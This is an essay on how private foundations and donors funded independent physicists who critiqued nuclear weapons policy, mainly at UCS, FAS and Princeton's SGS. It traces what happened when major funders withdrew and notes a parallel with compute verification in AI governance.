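# Philanthropic Support for Scientists in Arms Control Policy, and Its Counterpart in AI Governance

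## Physicists as outside advisers on nuclear weapons

Since the late 1960s, private foundations and individual donors, mostly in the United States, have paid physicists outside government to study nuclear weapons and arms control, meaning the agreements and practices that limit weapons or their testing, production, deployment or use. These physicists check official claims and criticise plans for new weapons and reactors. They also work out methods of verification, which is checking, by technical or other means, that a country is keeping an arms control agreement.

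Physicists can advise on nuclear weapons because many political disputes about them include a question that physics can answer. A government considering a ban on nuclear tests needs to know whether its instruments would detect a small bomb that the other side set off underground. A president considering a missile defence needs to know whether an attacker could overwhelm it with decoys or extra warheads. Negotiators who want to cap the ingredients of bombs need to know roughly how much of them exists. World arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 weapons to about 13,000, largely under treaties between Washington and Moscow. MIT's *Nuclear Arms Control with Physics* argues that such treaties are worth no more than the arrangements for verifying them.

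A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Hand explains in *Worriers and Optimists* that when a nucleus of fissile material splits, it gives off more neutrons than it absorbed, and those neutrons can go on to split other nuclei. Before 1940, many leading physicists supposed that a bomb would need tons of the rare isotope uranium-235. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, then calculated that one kilogram would be enough. The real figure is nearer 50 kilograms of uranium, but an aeroplane can still carry that much, and their memo helped to set off the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs.

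A more recent calculation may have influenced the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. During the talks, the Iranians refused to give up a reactor at Arak whose natural-uranium fuel would have yielded about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. Ali Ahmad, a young physicist at Princeton, calculated that using fuel with 3 percent uranium-235, instead of the natural 0.7 percent, would cut the yield to about 1 kilogram. His colleagues sent the result to both delegations, and the final deal included a change of fuel. Frank von Hippel, the physicist who led the work, acknowledges in the interviews published as *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) that the Princeton paper's influence is hard to judge. Some American officials told him afterwards that they had thought the idea came from a government laboratory and from the Chinese.

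### Inside and outside

For most of the Cold War, governments held the data that such calculations need. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built the warheads, promoted and licensed nuclear power stations, and had a large say in what the public learned about either. In 1971 it prepared to explode a five-megaton warhead under the Alaskan island of Amchitka. The president's science advisers had raised the possibility of an earthquake and a tsunami in a report, which the government kept secret until a lawsuit forced its release three days before the test. The commission went ahead, and no tsunami came. Its judgement may have been sound, but outsiders had little chance to check it in three days.

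The commission could be uncomfortable even with findings in its favour. When the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from weapons tests had killed 400,000 American infants, it asked two biologists at its Livermore weapons laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, to review the claim. They concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated and that the number was perhaps 4,000. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, the commission then suggested that the pair publish their criticism without their own estimate, and Gofman went to the newspapers.

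Kurt Gottfried, a theoretical physicist visiting MIT, argued in 1969 that the complexity of modern weapons would shut out voters and Congress even without secrecy. In *Founding Document* (Gottfried, 1969), he proposed that scientists take on the public evaluation of military technology, because he thought nobody else could do it thoroughly.

Many scientists were already evaluating nuclear weapons policy in private. Some worked at Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that design the warheads. Others sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Another group, JASON, dates from about 1960. The Wilson Center's *Interview with Frank von Hippel* (2023) describes it as 40 or 50 academics who spend part of each summer in La Jolla, California, working on problems they have agreed with the Defense Department and other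 agencies. All of these inside advisers see classified data and have the attention of officials, but they mostly cannot publish their conclusions.

An inside adviser can be right and still have no effect. In 1969 Joel Primack, a graduate student at Stanford, asked his supervisor Sidney Drell, who advised President Nixon, why policy was so stupid if the advice was good. Drell replied that he couldn't discuss the advice because it was secret. Primack and von Hippel spent the following summer studying cases in which such advice had later become public. They found that presidents and agencies sometimes used their scientific committees to lend respectability to decisions they had made for political reasons. In 1967, for example, President Johnson overrode his advisers' view that an effective missile defence was infeasible, and critics couldn't cite the advisers' reports because they were secret.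 Primack and von Hippel recommended that advisers correct the record in public when officials misrepresented their work. Primack heard that members of one presidential panel had been advised to resign if they were tempted to do this.

An outside analyst works on the same questions as one inside government but publishes without official approval. Von Hippel sees this as an advantage because officials have to read an analysis once it is public, in case a reporter or a congressman asks them about it. But outside analysts have less data and much less room for error. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who spent years as a public critic of the nuclear industry, thought that a government could survive a technical blunder but its critics could not, since opponents would search their work for mistakes and never let them forget one.

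Most of these stories come from people who chose the outside role and naturally dwell on the frustrations of the inside one. The two roles also depend on each other more than the stories suggest. In 2006, JASON estimated that the plutonium cores of American warheads would last at least a century. Outside critics of a costly plan to make new cores have relied on that estimate ever since, and they could hardly have produced it themselves.

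A few physicists advised the government and also criticised its policies in public. In 1951, at the age of 23, Richard Garwin turned a concept of Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam into a working hydrogen bomb design at Los Alamos. He later chaired JASON and advised administrations from Kennedy's to Obama's, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), on whose board he sat. In 1968 he and Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, criticised the government's missile defence plan in *Scientific American*, and the article drew many younger physicists into the debate. Garwin also gave Congress views that the White House did not always like. Von Hippel believes that such candour angered Nixon and led him to abolish his science advisory committee soon after his re-election.

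Kendall moved from advising the government to campaigning in public. He belonged to JASON from about 1960 until 1973, and by the time he left he was already running a public campaign over reactor safety. In an oral history, the American Institute of Physics' *Henry Kendall* (1986), he recalled no pressure to conform inside JASON, but said the government could decline to listen. He thought that only public pressure would ever slow the arms race, but that the public's side needed friendly insiders to keep the technical record straight, particularly where the government classified more than it should. He also thought that very few people could play both parts well at once. Garwin could, but his work on the hydrogen bomb gave him a credibility that few physicists have when they disagree with the Pentagon.

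### Three organisations

Manhattan Project scientists founded the oldest of the outside groups, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, in November 1945 and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) a few months later, according to the group's *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. They failed to win international control of atomic energy, but they helped to win the 1946 law that put the American programme under civilian control, against the testimony of Robert Oppenheimer, the government's most eminent adviser. FAS had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. It fell under suspicion in the McCarthy years for favouring arms control and did little until 1970, when Jeremy Stone took over and rebuilt it in Washington.

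The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) began as a protest at MIT during the Vietnam War. Students wanted a research strike. According to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, Gottfried rewrote their appeal in terms that senior professors might accept, and 50 of them signed it in December 1968, including the heads of physics, chemistry and biology. That text, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), proposed a continuing examination of government policy wherever science mattered to it, and opposed both missile defence and a larger nuclear arsenal. The signatories had lost patience with advising from inside government, and wrote of "a handful of eminent men who have tried but largely failed" to change policy that way. The strike took place on 4 March 1969, and that year Gottfried led the teams that wrote the group's first reports, on missile defence and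 on missiles with several warheads. Most of the group's hundreds of supporters then drifted away, and by early 1972 UCS amounted to Kendall and Daniel Ford, a young economist, working on reactor safety. It is now a large membership organisation, though members do not vote on its policy, and nuclear weapons are a small part of its work.

Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) has always been primarily a research group. Harold Feiveson, a physicist who had worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the State Department, and von Hippel, who had just left particle physics, started it in 1974. That year, India exploded a bomb made with plutonium from a supposedly peaceful programme. Their first target was an AEC plan to run the world's power stations on plutonium. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA’s Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025) gives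 1974 as the founding date, although the group spent its first quarter-century inside a centre for energy and environmental studies and became a separate programme only around 2000. Harvard and Stanford could take in twenty postdoctoral fellows at a time, while Princeton had one or two. Many of Princeton's fellows arrived as activists, and von Hippel treated them more or less as apprentices.

### Why the money had to be private

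Physicists who wanted to analyse nuclear weapons policy from outside government had poor prospects of support from universities or federal agencies. Von Hippel told Physics Today that university departments did not regard the work as physics, and that many physicists consulted for the government on weapons while few did unclassified research on them at their own universities (*MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions*, 2003). In the same article, Clifford Singer, who ran an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, said that scientists in interdisciplinary work had trouble getting tenure. Twenty years earlier, when public alarm about nuclear war was near its height, Schroeer (1983), in *Teaching about the arms race*, had found that the work attracted little recognition from colleagues and hardly any money. The Defense Department wanted research of direct use to its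 missions, and the National Science Foundation had difficulty supporting anything that touched the social sciences. Physicists themselves absorbed the view that this work was not physics. When von Hippel first lectured to physics departments about science advice, he had to suppress the feeling that he ought to be discussing physics.

Physicists who took government money had to work on the government's terms. Weapons research commonly requires a security clearance, and a physicist who has seen classified figures cannot freely publish them. Dependence on government funding can also discourage criticism in subtler ways. In 1971 von Hippel was working at Argonne, an AEC-funded laboratory near Chicago, when he and Primack published an article criticising the commission in a journal for spectroscopists. An AEC official telephoned the laboratory's director, and soon the head of von Hippel's division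 asked whether he planned to write any more like it. Von Hippel asked whether this was a matter of free speech, and heard no more about it. The official had some grounds for annoyance, since von Hippel had used laboratory resources and the article acknowledged the commission's support. Von Hippel was not punished, but he began to think that an AEC laboratory was the wrong place from which to criticise the AEC. Two years later he held a fellowship at the National Research Council, which does most of its studies at the request of government agencies. When he proposed a study of reactor safety, his adviser there called the subject "too hot for us".

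Outsiders disagree about how strictly to avoid government money. SGS once joined a university consortium funded by the agency that makes American warheads. Von Hippel believes the agency hoped to recruit the graduates for its laboratories. Alexander Glaser, now one of the programme's two directors, brought the money in, and von Hippel's impression is that Zia Mian, the other director, disapproved. Von Hippel told the Wilson Center that he could accept government grants as long as the group did not come to depend on them.

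That left foundations and private donors, who give in two main ways. A project grant pays for one defined task. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, gave the South Korean nuclear engineer Jungmin Kang two years' funding to oppose plans for separating plutonium in his country. Core support pays for an organisation's general work and lets its staff decide what that should be. SGS relied largely on core support. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, it sent its funders a progress report every year and, every two or three years, a proposal that essentially asked for more money to continue the same kind of work. Core support lets a group of critics drop what it is doing to check a new official claim, which it could not have written a project proposal for before the claim appeared.

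A similar arrangement is now developing in artificial intelligence, where the scarce material is compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Companies and governments hold most of the information about compute, and private donors are paying outside researchers to work on technical AI governance, the technical work that makes it possible to design, check or enforce rules for AI. Part of that work is compute verification, which means checking claims about where AI chips are and what their owners use them for. Its closest precedent is the physicists' advisory work on nuclear weapons.

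## How three groups of scientists were funded, and what happened when funders left

UCS, FAS and SGS all needed income that did not depend on the agencies they criticised. UCS asked the public for donations by post. FAS started on its members' dues, then added a charitable fund for research and came to rely mainly on grants. SGS was based at Princeton and supported by a few foundations that renewed their funding every few years. Between 2001 and 2024, four foundations stopped funding nuclear work, and some of the three groups were more exposed than others.

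### UCS and its members

UCS began with no income. Henry Kendall told the American Institute of Physics that he and his colleagues worked at home, used a copying machine at the Audubon Society, and paid small printing bills themselves. Then the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on reactor safety that lasted about two years. UCS was the main critic at the hearings and soon had to pay a lawyer. A few individuals, chiefly one woman in New York, gave thousands of dollars and later tens of thousands, and a handful of foundations later gave money too.

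In the mid-1970s, UCS hired a fundraiser who had worked in politics and began asking the public for donations by mail, partly to escape its dependence on such patrons. By 1986 it was mailing several million letters a year and had 100,000 members, most of them not scientists, and a budget of about $3.5 million. The average gift was $33, so one gift of that size from each member would have nearly covered the budget.

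People joined UCS when they were frightened. Membership jumped after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and again in the early 1980s, when officials in Washington were talking about winning a nuclear war. At other times, it was hard to interest people in nuclear weapons. Kendall started a study of the effects of nuclear war in the early 1970s, with a little money from MIT, but shelved it because he thought the public wasn't ready for it. UCS built a large arms control programme only after 1981. But members gave money without specifying how to spend it, so UCS could act quickly. It put together a newspaper advertising campaign on Three Mile Island in about a week.

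The Union of Concerned Scientists still raises most of its money this way. Its *Science Won't Be Silenced* (2025) reports more than 100,000 supporters, about as many as in 1986, but the group's budget has grown to around $50 million. Prices have roughly tripled since 1986, and much of the remaining growth comes from larger gifts. Over 4,300 people give at least $1,000 a year, and in 2025 the group received $7.7 million in bequests and other planned gifts, more than it received from all foundations combined.

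The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) received 69 percent of its 2016 operating income from members, according to its *Where Does UCS Funding Come From?*, and it put the share from individual donors at 90 percent for 2022. Foundations gave $6.4 million in both 2023 and 2024 and $6.7 million in 2025, between 12 and 17 percent of each year's revenue. UCS takes no grants from companies or governments.

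Foundations and members also give on different terms. In the year to September 2024, foundations restricted 87 percent of what they gave the Union of Concerned Scientists to a particular purpose or period, according to its *Financial Statements*. Individual donors restricted about 10 percent, excluding bequests. UCS therefore gets its core support mainly from members and uses foundation money to pay for particular projects.

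UCS also has savings. It spent about $20 million more than it took in over financial years 2023 and 2024, but investment gains covered most of the gap, and its net assets fell by less than $4 million. The unaudited accounts for 2025 show a surplus, although $3.4 million of that year's revenue was a one-off federal tax credit from the pandemic.

Nuclear arms were UCS's largest concern in 1986, but in 2025 it spent $5.8 million on global security, about 12 percent of its expenses, and $18.9 million on climate and energy. Spending on global security still rose by a fifth between 2023 and 2025, while foundations were leaving the subject. A foundation that gave up on nuclear weapons could do UCS only limited harm, and less than UCS's own board, which has many other issues competing for its attention. In 2026 UCS launched Science Rising, which UCS's *Catalyst* (2026) presents as a response to the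 Trump administration and a plan for what should follow it.

### FAS and its new subjects

FAS was tiny for most of the 2010s. Between 2011 and 2019 its revenue ranged from $1.1 million to $2.5 million a year, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists*. In the year to June 2017 it received only $630,000 in gifts and grants, and made more than that by selling assets. Two years later it spent $1.6 million. About a sixth of that went on pay and benefits for two specialists: Steven Aftergood, who worked on government secrecy, and Hans Kristensen, who directed its nuclear information project.

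The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had increased its revenue to $29.4 million by the year to June 2024. Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $53.7 million in grants to FAS from 56 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024. The Walton Family Foundation, endowed by the family that founded Walmart, gave $18.4 million of that. FAS's revenue over those years was about $80 million, so grantmakers supplied roughly two-thirds of it, though their accounting years don't exactly match FAS's.

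Little of this growth seems to have come from work on nuclear weapons. One 2024 grant, for research on alternatives to America's nuclear launch policy, was for $10,000. The Packard Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* lists four grants in 2025 and 2026, totalling $580,000, for tracking changes in federal datasets and for science policy. FAS also spent $7.2 million of federal awards in the year to June 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843* (2026), all but about $130,000 of it on regional food business centres. Its federal spending on those centres was more than UCS spent on global security, and over four times FAS's total spending in 2019.

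Grant income on this scale arrives unevenly. FAS took in $28.9 million in the year to June 2022 and spent $8.4 million, then took in $11.5 million the following year and spent $18.3 million. Charities usually record a multi-year grant in full when the funder commits it, so the second year's loss was less alarming than it looks. The expansion strained the organisation's administration. Auditors found a material weakness in its internal controls for the year to June 2024, though the next year's federal audit recorded no findings.

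At the start of 2026, FAS was a general science policy organisation with a nuclear project. In the *2025 annual report*, its chief executive, Daniel Correa (2025), highlighted work on wildfires, extreme heat, and the implications of AI for biological risks and nuclear weapons, along with the purchase of MetroLab Network, a charity concerned with state and local science policy. The nuclear staff still publish, and have been following construction at RAF Lakenheath, a British air base to which American nuclear weapons may have returned. They probably have a more secure employer than in 2017, but most of FAS's new money is for work other than theirs.

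### SGS and its foundations

SGS has no mass membership to ask for donations. Foundations have paid for its fellows, its journal and part of its senior researchers' salaries.

The evidence for the years before 2001 is thin. Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security programme, recalled in 2004 that Carnegie, Ploughshares, MacArthur and others had supported scholars at Princeton, Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution. Their ideas contributed to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, under which the United States paid to dismantle Soviet warheads and secure nuclear material. Benedict compared about $2 million of private money with a government programme of nearly $8 billion and thought it a good return. That comparison gives the scholars all the credit, but Congress and the Pentagon also had to be persuaded, and Benedict worked for one of the funders.

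From 2001 the record is much better. The MacArthur Foundation's *Princeton University, School of Public and International Affairs* lists these grants for SGS:

| Year | Purpose | Amount | Listed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Training researchers in arms control | $600,000 | 3 years |
| 2002 | Research and teaching to improve scientific advice | $1,350,000 | 6 years 9 months |
| 2005 | Workshop to plan a panel on fissile materials | $50,000 | 10 months |
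| 2005 | The International Panel on Fissile Materials | $2,120,604 | 8 years |
| 2005 | Research, training and work with analysts abroad | $2,176,390 | 8 years |
| 2011 | Study of the proliferation risks of small reactors | $330,000 | 4 years |
| 2012 | Work against plutonium separation, and against highly enriched uranium in Russia | $650,000 | 2 years 2 months |
| 2013 | Fellowships, seminars and part of staff salaries | $1,800,000 | 4 years |
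| 2013 | The journal *Science & Global Security* | $150,000 | 4 years |
| 2017 | Training and the journal | $2,050,000 | 6 years 8 months |
| 2018 | General operating support | $2,800,000 | 6 years |
| 2022 | Flexible support during MacArthur's exit | $1,000,000 | 4 years |

The listed amounts add up to $15.1 million. *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and von Hippel, 2023) gives a total of more than $18 million, and the list does not account for the difference.

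Only the 2018 and 2022 grants, a quarter of the listed money, were labeled core support. But von Hippel remembered SGS as relying largely on core support, and in practice he was probably right. More than half the money was for research and training, described in general terms. SGS's trainees are apprentices to its senior physicists, so a training grant lets the group choose the subject. The fissile materials panel received 14 percent of the money, and about 7 percent went to narrow tasks such as the study of small reactors.

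In 2018, MacArthur made its largest single grant to SGS, $2.8 million for general operations over six years, or about $467,000 a year. The 2017 training grant, which ran for six years and eight months, added another $307,500 a year. While the two overlapped, SGS received about $774,000 a year from them. The 2022 exit grant was worth $250,000 a year, so MacArthur's annual support fell by two-thirds once the older grants had run out.

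These yearly figures assume that SGS spent each grant evenly over the listed term, which may include extensions. For example, MacArthur awarded the two large grants of 2005 for five years but lists them at eight. Together they were worth $859,000 a year over five years, or $537,000 a year over eight. SGS may therefore have planned for more than $774,000 a year after 2018, in which case the cut was larger than these figures indicate.

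The Carnegie Corporation of New York has been the other steady supporter. Its grant list, *Princeton University*, shows grants for work on SGS's subjects in 2009, 2011, 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2021, most of them for two or three years. Carnegie described the early grants as projects on fissile material and nuclear energy, and the later ones more loosely as research, policy work and training. In June 2024, as MacArthur's programme was closing, Carnegie renewed its funding as core support, and it did so again in December 2025. The new label suggests that Carnegie was adjusting to MacArthur's absence. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether Carnegie also gave more.

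### Two foundations leave in 2001

In the 1990s many foundations paid for work on nuclear weapons, often in small amounts. Avner Cohen spent eight years researching his history *Israel and the Bomb*, with help from nine foundations. He thanks them in the National Security Archive's *Foundation Support*, starting with the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which ran a programme called Secure World, and including the John Merck Fund.

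Physics Today reported in 2003 that W. Alton Jones and the "Merck Company Foundation" of New Jersey had stopped funding international security work in autumn 2001. The second name looks like a mistake for the John Merck Fund. The fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* reports that it closed its disarmament programme that year. Since 1987 it had made 482 disarmament grants totalling $16.5 million, or about $34,000 each, to think tanks, Washington advocates and local groups near weapons plants. The fund's *Union of Concerned Scientists* (1996) records one grant for research, public education and media work by UCS's arms control programme.

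The fund's board was pleased with its grantees' work, but it left arms control because it thought a foundation of its size could change more in environmental policy than in the nuclear decisions of national governments. The fund kept supporting local groups near the weapons plants for another five years, so the policy researchers lost their funding first.

The timing was bad, because the fall in technology shares had already shrunk many endowments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a new funder in Washington whose only income came from AOL Time Warner stock, lost millions of dollars. Applicants then flooded it with requests, and it began to consider only invited proposals.

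SGS fared well because MacArthur stepped in. The foundation was already planning what became its $50 million programme to create posts for scientists, and Benedict told Physics Today that the departure of W. Alton Jones "made us feel we had a large obligation to remain in this field". SGS received $1.35 million in 2002, more than twice its grant of the year before, and FAS also benefited. But the rescue left the field more dependent on MacArthur. When Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group that MacArthur and Carnegie supported for years, later looked back on the field's funding in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he named only three large backers: MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund.

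### Hewlett's seven years

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began funding the field in 2008, when the prospects for arms control looked unusually good. Henry Kissinger and three other senior figures had just called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama was about to be elected president. Hewlett always meant the programme to be temporary but set no closing date. It made its last grants in 2014. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an assessment for the foundation by the consultancy ORS Impact, reports 128 grants worth $24.7 million.

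Hewlett's three main partners were the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Stanford University and the Ploughshares Fund, itself a grantmaker. SGS, UCS and FAS were not among them. Five organisations received more than half the money. Many of ORS Impact's interviewees thought foundations had paid for too much research and too little persuasion, and praised Hewlett for correcting this. They credited its grants with helping to win Senate approval in 2010 for New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons. Hewlett's departure therefore threatened campaigners more directly than physicists.

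The evaluation is still useful for its findings on core support, which few nuclear funders offered. Grantees said that when they applied for money, they could rarely predict which issue would be open to influence a year later. A general operating grant let them change course. One organisation used its grant to employ a half-time communications worker, who then recruited other groups to the New START campaign. Hewlett set more than 100 policy targets of its own, and its officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met theirs. ORS Impact was wary of that figure, since a grantee who admitted to missing a target might expect less money next time. The same incentive makes grantees unlikely to criticise operating grants.

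Other funders resented the way Hewlett left and told ORS Impact that they felt "blindsided". Hewlett had spent years bringing them together, and in its last years in the field it had started a joint project with Carnegie, MacArthur, Ploughshares and the Skoll Global Threats Fund to look for new ideas. It then decided to withdraw without consulting them.

### MacArthur's exit

The loss of MacArthur's funding was far larger. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. From 2015 to 2020 the foundation gave $100 million through what it called a Big Bet, a time-limited programme meant to achieve transformative change. An older estimate in Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* put nuclear grants from all the major American foundations at about $30 million a year. MacArthur was giving between $17 million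 and $20 million a year, so if the figures are comparable, it supplied more than half.

The Big Bet had two goals: a stronger and more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and a negotiated agreement between governments on weapons-usable material by 2030. In 2020 ORS Impact, which MacArthur had also hired, reviewed progress and found that grantees had produced credible policy proposals, kept channels open between hostile governments and contributed to small reductions in the production and storage of nuclear material. But it found no "line-of-sight" from this work to either goal. MacArthur decided to stop earlier than planned and to spend a final $30 million over three years on what it called a capstone.

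Grantees objected mostly to the timing. They called the decision "a big blow" and "really disappointing", according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said this was the time to put more money into solving nuclear problems. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* pointed to the range of work at risk, from university programmes to grassroots groups. Krepon argued that the field had achieved more with less money than any other field working on a problem as hard.

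All of these people had reason to want the money to continue, and MacArthur's forecast was sound. By December 2025, Carnegie was citing the erosion of long-standing arms control agreements to justify its own grant to SGS. A foundation that concludes its grants are unlikely to bring about a treaty by 2030 may reasonably spend the money elsewhere. The John Merck Fund had reached a similar conclusion in 2001.

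MacArthur's reasoning was weak because it judged the field by whether it was close to major policy victories. ORS Impact had warned in its Hewlett report that some aims of this kind needed years or decades of work, and that funders who focused on distant victories would overlook the progress that made them possible. MacArthur then adopted goals ten and fifteen years away that depended on the governments of nuclear-armed states, and left when its grantees could not show a path to them. Independent physicists are useful largely because they are ready when a need arises. Princeton could offer its calculation on Iran's Arak reactor in time because it already had someone able to do it, and no funder could have written that into a five-year plan. Such readiness is hard to value, and this argument could justify funding almost any group of experts indefinitely, but MacArthur could at least have assessed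 whether the field was ready to respond.

### The evaluation of the exit

MacArthur also paid for an evaluation of its departure and published a summary, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The evaluators held 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-two interviews were with grantees and 30 were with outsiders such as nuclear experts and other funders. The evaluators also read grant reports and counted publications and events.

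The evaluation covered nearly $26 million of the final grants. About half, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten "anchor" organisations, meant partly to give them time to find other funders. MacArthur gave SGS its $1 million in 2022 for the same reason, so SGS was presumably one of the ten. The other half funded efforts to bring new people into the field, research that challenged the theory of nuclear deterrence, and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

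All ten anchor organisations had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found some to replace MacArthur's. The evaluators rated this part of the programme "good progress", their highest rating. That seems generous, because more than half of the organisations had found nothing after up to three years of looking, and the others may have found only a little. Most of the grantees worried that they could not keep working as before. A couple thought that their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, while a couple were confident.

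Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how grantees felt, but they don't reliably measure what happened to them. The summary gives no budgets or staff numbers for the ten organisations. The last interviews took place in the year the programme closed, when groups that still had MacArthur's money could not yet know how they would manage without it. SGS's own grant had two years left.

A few MacArthur grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a shortage of money. MacArthur, the largest foundation in the field, had spent $5.5 million of its last grants on attracting newcomers while it was closing its own programme. Its staff concluded that a foundation should plan its exit from the start and be clear about it. The foundation also accepts that the programme ended at a sensitive time,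 when nuclear risks were rising.

### SGS after MacArthur

The departures did not threaten the survival of UCS or FAS. UCS had members and $70.6 million in net assets in September 2025, and FAS had found funders interested in other subjects. SGS had neither kind of support, and MacArthur's final grant to it runs out in 2026.

SGS had meanwhile taken on more responsibilities. In 2020 it took over an international school for young scientists that physicists at UCS had managed for several decades. That year Carnegie also gave Princeton a three-and-a-half-year grant, in partnership with the American Physical Society, to renew physicists' interest in nuclear risks. This effort grew into a Physicists Coalition with nearly 1,000 members by 2023. SGS also runs the fissile materials panel and edits its journal, both of which MacArthur used to fund. The school, panel and journal all need funding every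 year.

Carnegie is the only large funder remaining from the earlier period. Its December 2025 core grant to SGS lasts until the end of 2027. In September 2025, after a competition, it also awarded SGS a project grant to study whether new sensors, AI and missile defences could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. The project fits SGS's usual work, but Carnegie called the money one-time funding. Carnegie's core support comes two years at a time, about the length of a postdoctoral fellowship, whereas MacArthur's 2018 operating grant let SGS plan six years ahead.

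## Technical criticism of weapons and nuclear programmes

Because their salaries were paid, physicists at UCS, FAS and SGS could spend months testing a single official claim. By 1971, UCS had a routine. Henry Kendall told the American Institute of Physics that its members made a technical study, released it at a press conference and then testified to Congress, asking for an invitation if none arrived. Campaigners and congressional staff could then use the figures.

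Kendall also thought a study had to contain something new. He felt the 1969 reports on missile defence and multiple-warhead missiles added nothing to an argument that many other groups were already having. UCS had information on reactor safety that nobody else was explaining to the public, and the group soon became nationally known.

The 1969 reports did at least put UCS on the winning side of the argument about missile defence. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) recall that scientists argued an attacker could fool the interceptors with decoys or destroy the radars that guided them, and that the Soviet Union could always add enough missiles to get through. They write that these arguments "eventually carried the day" and became the basis of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited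 such defences. Bethe and Garwin had led the criticism, so they were judging the success of their own campaign. Government science advisers also warned repeatedly against putting several warheads on each missile, but the United States did so, and both countries' arsenals grew enormously in the 1970s.

### The 1984 study of missile defence

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to shoot down Soviet missiles. His programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. UCS could respond quickly because Kurt Gottfried had already gathered a group to study anti-satellite weapons. A year after the speech, it published *Space-Based Missile Defense*. Gottfried and Kendall chaired the panel, which included Hans Bethe, Richard Garwin and Noel Gayler, a retired admiral who had directed the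 National Security Agency.

The panel chose a method that did not depend on secret data. Long excerpts in The New York Review of Books show how it worked. The panel first assumed that every part of the defence would perform as well as the laws of physics allow, with instant detection, perfect aim and faultless software, and that the Soviet Union would not respond. If the defence looked impractical even under these assumptions, the classified details of the hardware hardly mattered.

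The engines of a Soviet missile burned for three to five minutes. During that time a single hit could destroy ten warheads, and the defenders could find the missile by its flame. Afterwards the missile released its warheads along with perhaps a hundred decoys, which were metal-coated balloons weighing 100 grams each. The defenders would then face hundreds of thousands of objects that looked alike. A defence of cities therefore had to destroy nearly all the missiles while their engines were burning, and because the Earth is round it had to do so from space.

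A satellite in low orbit passes close to any given missile field only about twice a day, so most of a fleet of satellites is out of range at any moment. Bethe and colleagues calculated how many orbiting mirrors it would take to reflect ground-based laser beams onto missiles. If a mirror needed five seconds for each missile and had 100 seconds, it could destroy 20. Stopping 1,400 missiles would take 70 mirrors within range and about 400 in all.

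The panel's March report estimated that a defence using lasers on satellites would need thousands of stations, which would cost more than $70 billion to launch. These estimates assumed that the Soviet Union would do nothing in response. The panel then considered what Soviet engineers could do. They could build faster-burning boosters, fill fake silos with cheap decoy missiles, place mines in orbit next to the American satellites, or rely on cruise missiles, which fly too low for a space weapon to hit. In addition, no one could test the software under a real attack. The panel concluded that a total defence was "unattainable" and thought a partial one would be dangerous, because it would work best against a Soviet force that an American first strike had already damaged.

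### The disputed number

In December 1984 the physicist Robert Jastrow, who had founded a NASA research institute, attacked the study in the magazine *Commentary*. Six members of the UCS group replied in March 1985, and he answered them. A Reagan Library folder of administration papers, *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), contains the whole exchange. Jastrow had heard that the satellite figure was wrong, so he checked it with a polar map, a sheet of celluloid and a pin, and got 200. He reported that physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had calculated that 90 would be enough.

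These are the estimates that the two sides cited for the number of laser satellites needed against the existing Soviet force:

| Who made the estimate | When | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| UCS panel, first report | March 1984 | 2,400 |
| UCS, testimony to Congress (according to Jastrow) | 1984 | 800 |
| UCS panel, book and *Scientific American* article | Autumn 1984 | 300 |
| Garwin (according to Jastrow) | December 1984 | 162 |
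| Ashton Carter, for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment | April 1984 | 160 |
| Livermore laboratory (according to Jastrow) | 1984 | 90 |

The panel admitted that its figure of 2,400 was wrong. It had treated all the Soviet missiles as if they were in one place, but the silos were spread across some 5,000 miles, so more satellites could reach some of them at any moment. It had also overlooked that a satellite can destroy a target faster when it is closer. In its defence, the panel pointed out that a Los Alamos physicist had made the same mistake four months after the panel issued its correction.

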